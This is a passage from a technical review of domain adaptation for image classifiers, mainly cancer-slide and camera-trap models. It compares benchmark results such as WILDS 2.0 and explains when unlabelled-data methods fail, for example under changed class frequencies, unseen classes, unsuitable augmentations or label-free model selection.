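| Mean teacher | Labelled source, unlabelled target | The averaged model's errors are not systematic | One run with two copies of the model; α, weight of the matching term |
| DANN | Labelled source, unlabelled target | Matching features brings the same classes together | One run with an extra classifier; λ, learning rates |
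| CORAL | Labelled source, unlabelled target | As for DANN, with averages and covariances capturing the difference | One run; weight of the penalty |
| SwAV | Unlabelled target, then labelled source | Features that group images well also separate the classes | Long pre-training, then a normal run; clusters, augmentation |
| Okapi | Labelled source, unlabelled target, site of each image | Similar images from different sites have the same label | One run with stored features; filters, number of matches |
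| Tent | Batches of target images only | Confident predictions are mostly right, and batches are typical | One small update per batch; batch size, learning rate |

Not all the unlabelled data in the target column came from the target sites. Sagawa and colleagues had no unlabelled pictures from the target camera traps, so they used pictures from thousands of other cameras. A network can still learn about variation between sites from these pictures, but they can't adapt it to a particular site.

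Choosing the settings is harder than the table suggests, because there are no target labels to test them against. Sagawa and colleagues found that the settings can greatly affect performance at new sites. Their experiments took about 7,000 hours on graphics processors.

A developer with labelled data from several hospitals can test adaptation settings before using them at a new one. They hide one hospital's labels, adapt the model to that hospital with various settings, and then use the labels to see which settings worked. Repeating this with other hospitals shows whether the same settings work best each time. If the best threshold, for example, differs between hospitals, there is little reason to expect any of those thresholds to suit the new hospital.

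## What adaptation has gained on real sites

Adapting models with unlabelled data has helped much less often on real sites than in the tests researchers used to develop the methods. In the largest early comparison, most methods did worse than standard training, and there were clear gains only on tissue slides and satellite images. Newer studies that start from foundation models report more gains, though choosing a better foundation model can improve performance more than adapting a weaker one.

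### The WILDS 2.0 comparison

Sagawa and colleagues published this comparison, WILDS 2.0, in 2021 and revised it in 2022. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets and ran more than 600 experiments. For each dataset, they tried ten random combinations of settings per method and kept the one that did best on labelled out-of-distribution validation data, separate from both the source data and the final test data. The tuning used no target labels, which is realistic, but a deployer would need labelled data from an additional site to do the same. They then repeated the training with 3 to 10 random seeds, depending on the dataset.

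The table gives accuracy for Camelyon17, macro F1 at new cameras for the camera-trap dataset iWildCam, and accuracy in the worst-performing region for the satellite dataset FMoW, all as percentages. Every method used augmentation.

| Method | Camelyon17, source hospitals | Camelyon17, new hospital | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.6 | 82.0 | 32.2 | 34.8 |
| SwAV | 92.3 | 91.4 | 29.0 | 36.3 |
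| Noisy Student | 93.2 | 86.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 |
| CORAL | 90.4 | 77.9 | 27.9 | 34.1 |
| FixMatch | 91.3 | 71.0 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| DANN | 86.9 | 68.4 | 31.9 | 34.6 |
| Pseudo-Label | 91.3 | 67.7 | 30.3 | 33.7 |
| Standard training with true labels for the extra images | – | – | 44.0 | 58.7 |

On Camelyon17, the methods had about 600,000 unlabelled patches from the new hospital. SwAV and Noisy Student raised accuracy there and cut its standard deviation between seeds from 7.4 points to about 2. CORAL, FixMatch, DANN and Pseudo-Label lowered accuracy. CORAL's loss of 4 points could be chance, because even with ten seeds per method the difference would have a standard error of about 3 points. The other three losses are too large to be chance.

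FixMatch raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.3% at the source hospitals but lowered it by 11 points at the new one. A team that tested its adapted model only on source slides would have concluded that adaptation had worked.

The gain from SwAV may not come entirely from using the new hospital's slides. The Camelyon17 network started from random weights, whereas the networks for iWildCam and FMoW had already been pre-trained on everyday photographs. SwAV was therefore the only pre-training the tumour classifiers received, and Sagawa and colleagues did not try it on source slides alone. Gao and colleagues later tested stain colour jitter, which reached 90.5% without any images from the new hospital.

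For iWildCam, which had no unlabelled images from the target cameras, no method beat standard training. Standard training reached 44.0 when given true labels for the extra images, so those images contained a lot of useful information that the adaptation methods failed to extract. This comparison slightly favours the fully labelled run. About 13% of the extra images show species that are absent from the labelled training and test sets, so any pseudo-label for them has to be wrong. Sagawa and colleagues removed these images before the fully labelled run, which a deployer without labels couldn't do.

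On FMoW, Noisy Student gained 3 points, about an eighth of the 24 points gained with true labels. The extra images came from the target itself (satellite pictures from the later years on which the model was tested).

The methods did no better on the other five datasets. For the two text datasets, the table includes masked language modelling, which pre-trains a model to fill in hidden words in unlabelled text.

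| Dataset | Measure | Standard training | Best adaptation method | Worst adaptation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads | Detection accuracy, % | 50.5 | 49.3 (Noisy Student) | 42.7 (Pseudo-Label) |
| Poverty maps | Correlation, urban or rural, whichever is worse | 0.49 | 0.45 (SwAV) | 0.30 (FixMatch) |
| Molecules | Average precision, % | 28.3 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) | 19.7 (Pseudo-Label) |
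| Online comments | Accuracy in the worst group, % | 66.6 | 66.9 (Pseudo-Label) | 65.7 (masked language modelling) |
| Product reviews | Accuracy for the author at the 10th percentile, % | 54.2 | 53.9 (masked language modelling) | 52.3 (Pseudo-Label) |

There was less to gain on the text datasets, since true labels for the extra text raised the scores only to 69.4% and 56.4%. Sagawa and colleagues report results for 35 combinations of method and dataset across all eight datasets, and five beat standard training, one by only 0.3 points.

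### The same code on sketches

Errors in the code could have produced such poor results, so Sagawa and colleagues ran the same implementations on DomainNet, a standard test of adaptation. The source data were labelled photographs of objects, and the target data were sketches of the same kinds of object. Models given standard training classified 35.9% of the sketches correctly, compared with 50.2% for FixMatch, 39.7% for Noisy Student, 39.4% for DANN, 38.2% for SwAV and 36.1% for Pseudo-Label. Only CORAL did worse, at 33.6%.

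This makes coding errors an unlikely explanation, at least for the five methods that improved. However, Sagawa and colleagues followed common practice in this test and chose the settings using labels for the sketches, whereas on WILDS they chose them using other sites. The sketch test therefore can't rule out that the methods failed on WILDS partly because settings that suited the validation site did not suit the target.

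### What could explain the pattern

Noisy Student beat FixMatch on FMoW as well as on Camelyon17, which fits Sagawa and colleagues' suggestion that updating pseudo-labels at every step does harm. But FixMatch beat Noisy Student by more than 10 points on sketches, which is evidence against update frequency as a general explanation. Frequent updates might still do harm when the first pseudo-labels are bad, but testing that would require running one method at two update frequencies.

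Another possible explanation is that the unlabelled data have to come from the target site. The clear gains were on two datasets that had target data, which iWildCam lacked. But the wheat, poverty, molecule and review datasets also had target data, and adaptation did not help on any of them. These experiments used only one kind of unlabelled data per dataset, so they don't isolate the effect of its origin. In the closest thing to a direct test, which used true labels, adding about 270,000 reviews by the target authors raised the product-review score from 54.2% to 56.4%, while adding nearly 3 million by other authors raised it only to 54.7%. Origin clearly mattered more than quantity in that test, but it covered a single text dataset, and the result may not carry over to pseudo-labels.

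Good augmentations could also matter, because Noisy Student, FixMatch and SwAV all depend on them. The wheat, molecule and text experiments had none, so adaptation could have failed there for that reason or because of the nature of the task. Adaptation also failed in the camera-trap and poverty-map experiments, which did have augmentations, so having them is not enough, although it may be necessary. The experiments isolate the effect of augmentation only for standard training.

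### Newer networks on the same datasets

Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2022 that whether a method helps can depend on the network. They repeated the iWildCam experiment with ConvNeXt, a newer network design, in place of the ResNet that WILDS 2.0 had used. Standard training improved from 32.2 to 33.3 and FixMatch from 31.0 to 35.2, so FixMatch now did better than standard training instead of worse. Their own method, Okapi, reached 36.1, but Gao and colleagues later got 36.5 without unlabelled data by pasting animals onto new backgrounds.

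Okapi's other gains are less certain. On poverty maps, its correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.53 for standard training, but both varied by about 0.1 between test splits. On online comments, it scored 69.7%, compared with 68.5% for standard training. Standard training had scored 66.6% on the same comments in WILDS 2.0, so repeating it changed the score more than Okapi did.

Foundation models have since raised the scores much further. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2025) left CLIP unchanged and trained a smaller network beside it on the source sites. At each new site, the system summarises 16 unlabelled images and uses the summary to adjust its predictions for all the other images there. With the larger version of CLIP, it reached 96.1% on Camelyon17, 48.6 on iWildCam and 46.7% on FMoW. The iWildCam score is higher than the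 44.0 that the older network reached with true labels from thousands of extra cameras, but the FMoW score is still well below the 58.7% reached with labelled target images.

Most of this improvement doesn't come from the 16 images. Chi and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately with the smaller version of CLIP:

| System | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst region (%) |
|---|---|---|
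| CLIP without further training | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| Trained on source sites, no target images | 33.2 | 36.0 |
| Adaptation module added, ordinary training | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| Adaptation module added, trained one site at a time | 35.2 | 40.9 |

The 16 images helped only when the system had been trained to adapt to individual source sites. The gain was 2 points on iWildCam and 5 on FMoW, which is useful for so few images. On Camelyon17 there was almost nothing left to gain, because Gao and colleagues had already reached 96.0% by fine-tuning CLIP on source slides alone. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) also finds that fine-tuning substantially improves CLIP's poor performance on iWildCam and FMoW.

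### Pathology foundation models

The most encouraging recent results come from cancer slides. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues adapted two pathology foundation models, UNI and CONCH-v1.5, to distinguish subtypes of lung and kidney cancer in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (2026). They fine-tuned each model on 300 labelled patches from one hospital and 300 unlabelled patches from another. Like CORAL, their method makes features from the two hospitals more alike, but it does so class by class, using the model's predictions as labels for the unlabelled patches.

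Balanced accuracy at the target hospital rose by 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the cancer, and 93% of the hospital pairs improved. The gains were almost as large on target patches not used in the adaptation. However, these target sets contained equal numbers of the two subtypes, which a hospital can't arrange without labels. With a 70/30 split, the gains shrank to between 2 and 6 points, which is probably a better guide to what a hospital should expect.

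This study also gives some evidence that images from the target hospital help. For lung cancer with UNI, adapting from several source hospitals to the target raised accuracy by about 6 points. Using the same objective to align four source hospitals with one another, without target images, raised it by about 2 points.

The same group then worked on whole slides, where a classifier has to combine the features of thousands of patches. It usually learns how much weight to give each patch, which is called attention. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptMIL*, tried adding a standard feature-matching penalty while the classifier learned these weights. This lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of task and foundation model. Their two-stage alternative improved it in eight of the nine:

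1. Train a layer that makes source and target features more alike, while combining the patches by a plain average.
2. Freeze that layer, then learn the attention weights from labelled source slides alone.

Their tests included all five Camelyon17 hospitals, with each one in turn as source and as target. These are the balanced accuracies for detecting cancer, averaged over the hospital pairs:

| Foundation model | No adaptation | Standard adaptation | Two-stage adaptation | Trained on target labels |
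|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 72.8% | 72.3% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| H0-mini | 81.2% | 70.3% | 89.3% | 84.9% |
| CONCH-1.5 | 96.4% | 86.1% | 95.6% | 98.4% |

CONCH-1.5 did much better without adaptation than the other two models did with the best adaptation. A hospital that can choose its foundation model should therefore compare several before adapting one. Each hospital had only 12 to 26 slides with cancer, so the differences between methods are not accurate to the decimal places reported. The small samples probably also explain why H0-mini did better after adaptation than when trained on the target hospital's own labels.

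The standard approach's failure would be hard to notice in use because both the error on source labels and the difference between hospitals fell during training, as they should. But the classifier reduced the difference partly by changing which patches it attended to. On the lung task with UNI, the 50 highest-weighted patches received 2.8 times the share of total attention that they did without adaptation. Concentrated attention isn't harmful in itself, so this doesn't prove that the change in attention caused the loss of accuracy. The success of the two-stage method, which prevents the penalty from affecting attention, supports that explanation.

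Even the two-stage method doesn't help every hospital. On the lung task, it did worse than no adaptation in 13% of hospital pairs with UNI and in 37% with CONCH-1.5, the stronger model.

### Adapting during use at hospitals

Test-time adaptation, which needs no source data, has gained much less on tissue slides. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of sixteen such methods on slides from the five Camelyon17 hospitals and on a separate set of colorectal slides. The 2,958 runs used five networks, including the pathology foundation model Phikon-v2, and some were done without adaptation as a control.

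Averaged over networks and datasets, the best methods, including Tent, raised AUROC by only 0.001. Some methods did serious harm. T3A was the worst, lowering AUROC by 0.134 and raising calibration error by 0.199. It replaces the final classifier with averages of confidently classified target images. Replacing the normalisation statistics, the cautious first step of Tent, lowered AUROC by 0.016.

Calibration error, which can reveal improvements in the probabilities that AUROC misses, didn't fall by more than 0.001 either. In 54 runs, it rose by more than 0.05 while AUROC hardly changed, so a hospital monitoring only AUROC would have missed the harm. Bahumanya and colleagues used the recommended settings with one small update per batch, and they updated only the last layers of the transformer and foundation models. Stronger updates might have achieved more, but they might also have done more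 damage. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) reports that shifts in medical images can merge the feature clusters of different classes, which biases the predictions and makes methods like Tent likely to fail.

### Foundation models at camera traps

The need for adaptation varies widely between camera-trap sites. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a foundation model for recognising species, at 546 cameras, giving it the list of species expected at each one. Without adaptation, balanced accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. Adaptation could therefore improve accuracy much more at the second group than at the first.

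Adapting to a single camera is difficult even with true labels. At 20 of the cameras, Jeon and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the model on all the labelled pictures so far and tested it on the next period. Accuracy averaged 53.2%, compared with 75.8% without adaptation. The two most common species make up about 71% of the pictures at a typical camera, which leaves few examples of the others to train on, and the animals and vegetation also change between periods. Accuracy rose to 82.2% when the researchers corrected for the imbalance and limited how much of the model could change. Unsupervised adaptation would face both problems and would also have to guess the labels.

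### Choosing among adapted models

Published gains usually assume well-chosen settings, but a deployer has to choose them without target labels. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, measured how much accuracy is lost at this step. They applied ten adaptation methods to eleven shifts in brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images. They saved more than 80,000 models throughout training and tested 13 label-free criteria for choosing one. Some criteria use the model's performance on source data, and others use properties of its predictions at the target, such as confidence.

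The best model in each pool averaged 84.5% balanced accuracy, close to the 87.5% from training on labelled target data, and it beat the best model without adaptation in all eleven cases. But the model picked by the most successful label-free criterion averaged only 78.2%. Even this figure is optimistic, because the most successful criterion varied from case to case and identifying it would have required labels.

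Part of the 6-point gap may be due to luck in selecting the model. For the brain scans, Xiong and colleagues picked the best of well over a thousand models using the same 100 or so people on whom they reported its accuracy, so it would probably do worse on new patients. Luck can't explain all of the gap, however, because the chest X-ray sets were much larger and the gap was over 10 points in one of those cases.

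The criteria were also inconsistent. In one transfer between two types of retinal image, one criterion ranked the models from one adaptation method well (a rank correlation of 0.88) but ranked those from another in partly reversed order (−0.42). Averaging the predictions of the models picked by all 13 criteria avoids relying on any one of them, and this method scored 78.0% on average. On one pair of chest X-ray collections, though, it scored 55.1%, barely better than guessing, while the best single criterion picked a model that scored 74.9%.

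## Where assumptions about unlabelled data fail

Adaptation can make a model worse when the unlabelled data don't meet a condition that the method depends on. Before adapting the model, a hospital can check some of these conditions, such as whether its slides are a fair sample of its patients. It can check others only roughly, and it can't use unlabelled data to detect a difference in labelling rules.

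### Equal class frequencies

Matching source and target features, as DANN and CORAL do, works properly only if each class is about equally common at both sites.

Suppose 50% of the patches at the source hospitals contain tumour, but only 10% at the fourth hospital. Take 1,000 patches from each group, and assume that training has made the two groups' feature distributions identical and that the classifier makes no mistakes on the source patches. The classifier then labels 500 source patches as tumour, and because the distributions are identical, it also labels 500 of the fourth hospital's patches as tumour. Only 100 of that hospital's patches contain tumour, so it mislabels at least 400 normal patches. Its accuracy there is at most 60%, whereas labelling every patch normal would give 90%.

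A different classifier wouldn't solve this, because any classifier that uses these features flags the same share of patches in the source data and at the fourth hospital. If it flags 30%, it misses at least 200 source tumours and wrongly flags at least 200 healthy patches at the fourth hospital. Whatever share it flags, its error rates on the two datasets add up to at least 40 percentage points, the difference in tumour prevalence between them.

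Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates at the source and the target, d_Y is the distance between the two sites' class frequencies, and d_Z is the distance between their feature distributions. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For distributions P and Q with average M,

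d = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

The proof bounds d_Y, the distance between the true class frequencies at the source and at the target, by the sum of three distances: from the true to the predicted frequencies at the source, from the predicted frequencies at the source to those at the target, and from the predicted to the true frequencies at the target. The first is at most √ε_S and the third at most √ε_T, because a model with few errors predicts each class about as often as it occurs. The second is at most d_Z, because the predictions depend only on the features, and processing two distributions in the same way can't move them further apart. So √ε_S + √ε_T is at least d_Y − d_Z, and squaring gives the bound.

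For prevalences of 50% and 10% and perfectly matched features, d_Y is 0.38 and the bound is about 7 percentage points, much weaker than the 40 points from simple counting. Zhao and colleagues say that their bound isn't always the tightest. It mainly shows that closer matching reduces d_Z and so raises the smallest possible total error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore calls methods that match features while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ.

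Equal class frequencies don't guarantee success either. Zhao and colleagues construct a problem in which half the inputs at each site belong to each class, and one classifier labels every input correctly. They then shift the inputs so that the two sites' distributions match exactly. This places every source example of one class on target examples of the other, so any classifier's error rates at the two sites add up to 100%. The lower bound is zero in this case, so it can't be used to predict the failure.

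In practice, source accuracy does not show when adaptation is failing. When Zhao and colleagues ran DANN on four transfers between collections of digit images, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The share of patches that the model flags is a better measure for a hospital to watch. If half the source patches contain tumour and the flagged share climbs from 20% to 48% during adaptation, the matching is probably pushing healthy tissue into the tumour region.

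### Correcting for changed frequencies

Other kinds of adaptation also perform worse when class frequencies change. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 methods on 56 source–target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. They resampled each target to change its class frequencies by varying amounts, producing 560 pairs in all. Most methods helped when the frequencies changed little or not at all. Under the most severe changes, every popular method except Noisy Student did worse than standard training on source data.

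They then added two corrections that work with almost any adaptation method:

1. Balance the training data. Sample the source data so that all classes are equally common. Before each pass through the data, give the target images pseudo-labels and sample them so that all pseudo-labels are equally common too.
2. After training, estimate the class frequencies at the target. Multiply the model's probability for each class by that class's estimated frequency, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

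If the pseudo-labels are mostly right, the first step gives the network similar mixtures of tumour and normal tissue from both sites, so matching their features no longer forces healthy patches onto tumour features. The second step adjusts the predicted probabilities to the true prevalence. At a prevalence of 10%, an 80% probability of tumour becomes 31%.

The two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when frequencies changed greatly, but had an effect of less than half a point when frequencies stayed the same. With both steps, FixMatch did best on images and a variant of DANN did best on tables, while standard source training with only the second step did best on text. Methods designed for changed frequencies, including a reweighted DANN from the 2020 paper, often failed to beat standard training.

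The second step can give wrong results when the appearance of a class has also changed. Suppose half the patches at the fourth hospital contain tumour, just as at the source hospitals, but the local stain makes tumours fainter. The model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% while its specificity stays at 70%, so it now flags 40% of patches. The usual estimate, which assumes that sensitivity is still 90%, gives a prevalence of (0.40 − 0.30)/0.60, or 17%. The correction then multiplies the odds of tumour by 0.2, which makes the model miss even more tumours. For example, a tumour patch that the model had given a probability of 80% drops to 44%, and the model calls it normal.

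Garg and colleagues point out that such combinations occurred during the COVID-19 epidemic, when the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus itself. In their tests, the second step slightly worsened the results of Tent, Noisy Student and updating normalisation statistics when the change in frequencies was small. A hospital can compare the estimated prevalence with its diagnostic records and check how the predictions change across plausible values. If 17% and 50% are both plausible, the correction is too uncertain to apply automatically.

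The best method for one kind of shift can be among the worst for another. In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) compared 20 adaptation methods that don't train a deep network, on simulated data with known shifts and on real data. One method, which maps the source data onto the target data by moving it the smallest total distance, raised accuracy from 66% to 82% when only the appearance of the classes changed, but lowered it from 85% to 57% when only their frequencies changed. Methods that reweight the source examples stayed between 83% and 86% when frequencies changed but gained little when appearance changed. On real data, where the type of shift was unknown, simple linear transformations such as CORAL gave modest gains with the least risk.

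### Classes the model has never seen

A classifier divides all its probability among the classes it was trained on, so it cannot output "none of these". Suppose a camera-trap model is trained on coyotes, bobcats and deer, and a new camera also photographs grey foxes. Its pictures include 300 of coyotes and 100 of foxes. At a confidence threshold of 95%, 240 of the coyote pictures pass with the correct pseudo-label and 40 of the fox pictures pass as coyotes, so one in seven coyote pseudo-labels is wrong.

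The 40 mistakes all look alike, and no picture in the training data is labelled "fox" to counteract them. Training on them makes the model more confident that the other 60 foxes are coyotes. After another round, 90 fox pictures might pass the threshold, and an ecologist who relied on the results could count almost 400 coyotes instead of 300. The model could also start to label some bobcats that resemble foxes as coyotes.

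Matching features has a similar effect, because it forces the network to place the foxes among the species it knows. Balancing the pseudo-labels can make this worse if a known species doesn't live at the site. Suppose there are no bobcats, and the model labels 15 foxes as bobcats. If coyotes have 300 pseudo-labels, balancing shows the network each of those 15 mislabelled pictures about 20 times as often as each picture labelled coyote.

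The extra camera-trap pictures in WILDS 2.0 posed this problem. It also arises for a tumour classifier when a hospital treats a disease that never occurred at the source hospitals.

If a group of target images lies far from all source images in the network's features, the images may belong to a class the model lacks. But a new stain or background can have the same effect, and foxes that look very like coyotes may lie close to the source images even if the source data had no foxes. Local knowledge is often more useful, because a regional species list or the hospital's list of diagnoses can reveal a missing class before anyone runs the model.

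The simplest response is to group the target images by their features and look at a few from each group before adapting. The deployer can leave unfamiliar groups out of the training and send them to an expert. Statistical methods can estimate the share of a new class if the known classes look exactly the same at both sites, because any target data that no mixture of known classes can explain must then be new. At a camera with a new background, these methods could report ordinary coyotes as a new species. Garg and colleagues mention these methods but don't test them.

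### Unlabelled data that don't represent the site

Sagawa and colleagues sort unlabelled data by whether it comes from source sites, validation sites, target sites or extra sites that have no labels. Only about 9,000 of the roughly 59,000 unlabelled images they collected for their wheat dataset came from the target farms. If a developer pooled all the unlabelled images and matched their average features to those of the labelled data, the target farms would contribute only 15% of the average. The measured difference between the labelled and unlabelled data could shrink a great deal while the target farms remained as different from the labelled data as before.

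The remedy is to measure the difference for the target site separately and, where possible, to adapt on its images alone.

A collection from the right site can also misrepresent that site if someone has filtered the data. Suppose the fourth hospital's digital archive contains only slides that its pathologists sent for a second opinion. Tumour appears in 40% of patches in the archive but in 10% of patches in routine work. A method could estimate the archive's prevalence perfectly and still be wrong for routine work, where the hospital will use the model. A patch that scored 80% on balanced data gets a corrected probability of 73% with the archive's prevalence but 31% with the routine prevalence.

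If software filters out blurred slides before they reach the archive, adaptation never prepares the model for blur, and label-free accuracy estimates describe only the sharp slides. The remaining images may look normal, so the deployer should compare the collection with the laboratory's register. A gap in the dates, or a department with no slides, suggests a filter. Taking every slide from several consecutive weeks avoids most filters, though it may miss rare diseases and seasonal changes.

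### Streams in which similar cases arrive together

Test-time adaptation is more prone to this problem because it learns from small batches in the order they arrive. A camera trap produces a burst of photos of one animal, and a scanner produces many patches from one slide.

If a network has a feature that equals +1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue, its mean over balanced data is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. In a batch with 90% tumour, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6. Normalising with these values changes the feature to 0.33 for tumour patches and −3 for normal ones, so the evidence for tumour is a third as strong. If every patch in the batch contains tumour, the mean is 1, each patch gets 0, and the evidence disappears.

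Errors can also build up over a long stream. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024), Cygert, Sójka and colleagues tuned Tent on one set of artificially damaged photographs and tested it on another. Tent's accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 53.6% for the model without adaptation. When they ran through the test images ten times and chose the settings by the same rule, accuracy fell to 28.7%. The best settings still gave 60.4%, so Tent could cope with the longer stream, but the tuning procedure didn't find those settings.

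When images of the same class also arrived closer together, some ways of choosing settings lost more compared with tuning on target labels. The tests used ordinary photographs, so the exact losses may differ on slides or camera-trap pictures.

MEMO was less sensitive to its settings than the other methods that Cygert and colleagues tuned. It starts from the original model for every image, so mistakes can't accumulate, but it was about ten times slower than the others. A hospital could instead reset its model every night, fill each batch with patches from many slides, or keep the source hospitals' normalisation statistics. Mixed batches delay the results, and keeping the old statistics gives up the part of the correction that handles a new stain.

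If the adapted model starts giving the same answer for many cases in a row and a saved copy of the original doesn't, the order of the cases is a likely cause.

### Augmentations that change the answer

Consistency training assumes that the correct label stays the same when an image is altered. Even a small shift can violate this assumption on Camelyon17, where the label depends only on the central square of the patch. If a tumour reaches five pixels into the square from the left, shifting the image six pixels to the left moves the tumour out of the square. The correct label is now "normal", but consistency training still pushes the model to predict "tumour". Flips and quarter turns are safe because they keep the same tissue in the central square.

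Colour can also carry diagnostic information. Unusually dark nuclei are one sign of cancer, so a strong change to the haematoxylin could make normal nuclei look suspicious. On slides where a brown stain marks a protein, the pathologist may be grading the depth of the brown.

In the theorem on consistency training by Wei and colleagues, the guaranteed limit on the student's error rises with the share of images that augmentation can turn into another class. In the earlier example, where c was 6, each percentage point of such images adds 2.4 points to the limit. If 5% of patches have this problem, the limit rises by 12 points.

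Detection and regression need more care than classification because cropping or enlarging an image can change the correct count or measurement. If a photograph shows 40 wheat heads and a crop keeps 60% of it, the crop contains about 24. A model trained to answer 40 for both would learn to count heads that aren't there. Software can move the bounding boxes with the image and drop those outside the crop, but it still needs a rule for heads cut by the edge. Enlarging a scan by 20% makes a 10-millimetre lesion look 12 millimetres long, so the predicted size must also increase by 20%.

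Sagawa and colleagues point out that pseudo-labelling doesn't carry over directly to regression either. A predicted number usually comes without a class probability to compare with a threshold.

Some popular tests make augmentation look more reliable than it is. Cygert and colleagues warn that several test-time methods use alterations, such as blur and noise, that the tests also apply as artificial damage. Success on these tests doesn't show that the alterations resemble the differences between two hospitals.

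The developer can often check an augmentation on labelled source data. If the tumours are outlined, software can recompute the label after each shift and count how often it changes. To check colour changes, a pathologist could label original and altered patches in mixed order. If the labels for the two versions differ more often than when the pathologist sees the same patch twice, the alteration is too strong. A narrower range of alterations is safer but does less to connect images from different sites.

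### Choosing settings without target labels

Tuning without target labels can erase a method's advantage. Suppose method A scores between 60% and 75%, depending on its settings, and method B scores between 70% and 72%. A ranks higher in a paper that reports results at the best settings, but B is the better choice for a hospital that has no labels to tell good settings from bad ones.

Choosing a model without target labels often loses enough accuracy to change conclusions about adaptation as a whole. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found that adaptation methods differed less than earlier papers had suggested, and that the accuracy lost by choosing without target labels was much larger than those differences.

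The same researchers compared selection criteria in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022). They ran ten adaptation methods, each with 100 random settings, on 31 transfers and saved a million snapshots of the models. The main kinds of label-free criterion were:

- Source accuracy assumes that the best model at the source is also best at the target.
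- Deep embedded validation (DEV) gives more weight to source examples that resemble target ones. You and colleagues proposed it in 2019 in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, because a shift can break the link between source and target error.
- Entropy favours models that are confident on target images.
- Clustering criteria group the target images by their features and measure how well the groups match the predicted classes.

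These criteria share weaknesses with accuracy estimation. For example, if a model sorts slides by stain and calls the dark group tumour, its features match its predictions very well, even if those predictions are wrong. Source accuracy was still the best criterion on average for six of the ten methods, ahead of more elaborate alternatives.

A criterion that has a high rank correlation with accuracy can still lead to a poor choice, because the deployer uses only the top model. In one transfer from photographs to artworks, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with accuracy. Yet models with accuracies from 40% to 70% had almost the same entropy, so the choice among them was close to arbitrary. Musgrave and colleagues therefore used a correlation that gives more weight to models with high scores or high accuracy, which was only 0.25 in this case.

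Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, tested 15 criteria, using separate target images for adaptation, selection and final testing. The criteria included V-measure, one of the clustering criteria, and soft neighbourhood density, which favours models that place each target image close to many others. These are some of the average accuracies over 21 transfers.

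| Adaptation method | Chosen with target labels | V-measure | Source accuracy | Entropy | Soft neighbourhood density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum class confusion | 72.4% | 69.7% | 69.1% | 65.3% | 35.1% |
| DANN | 68.3% | 64.6% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 46.5% |
| Maximum classifier discrepancy | 67.8% | 60.3% | 63.8% | 56.4% | 13.7% |

The model without adaptation, chosen by source accuracy, scored 63.5%. DANN scored almost 5 points higher when chosen using target labels, but only 1 point higher when chosen by V-measure, and it did worse than no adaptation when chosen by source accuracy. The most successful method, minimum class confusion, discourages the model from spreading its probability over several classes. It kept about 70% of its possible gain when chosen by V-measure.

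One safeguard is to include the original model among the candidates. Ericsson and colleagues did this when they adapted models without source data, but many selection criteria still ranked a model damaged by adaptation first. In the worst cases, selecting by entropy led to models with accuracies below 5%, although an unadapted model with 56% accuracy was available. Criteria that reward confidence or tidy clusters don't reliably favour the original model, because a damaged one may score better on both.

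In test-time adaptation, the criterion used to choose settings can reverse the ranking of methods. When Cygert and colleagues tuned methods on target labels, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth. Under four of the five label-free criteria, Tent did better than EATA. Choosing Tent's settings by entropy, which Tent itself minimises, gave 5.3% accuracy on one dataset where the unadapted model reached 53.6%. It is therefore safer to judge a method by a measure it doesn't train on.

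When to stop training is also a setting. In Garg and colleagues' tests, using source rather than target labels to choose the stopping point changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data.

Lalou and colleagues had the most success with circular validation, which adapts from source to target, labels the target data with the resulting model, and adapts back. Its score is the share of source labels that it recovers. Across their experiments, this score correlated with target accuracy at 0.71, compared with 0.06 or less for DEV and entropy. Even so, models with scores near 1 ranged in accuracy from 50% to 100%. Some methods lost up to 10 points when the researchers replaced target labels with a label-free criterion.

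### Newer criteria based on agreement

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) reports a test of model selection on iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset. The model with the highest source accuracy scored 9.8 points below the best candidate, while the model that agreed most with the combined predictions of all the candidates scored only 0.9 points below it.

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, use a more selective version of this idea:

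1. For each adaptation method, every criterion nominates its favourite snapshot.
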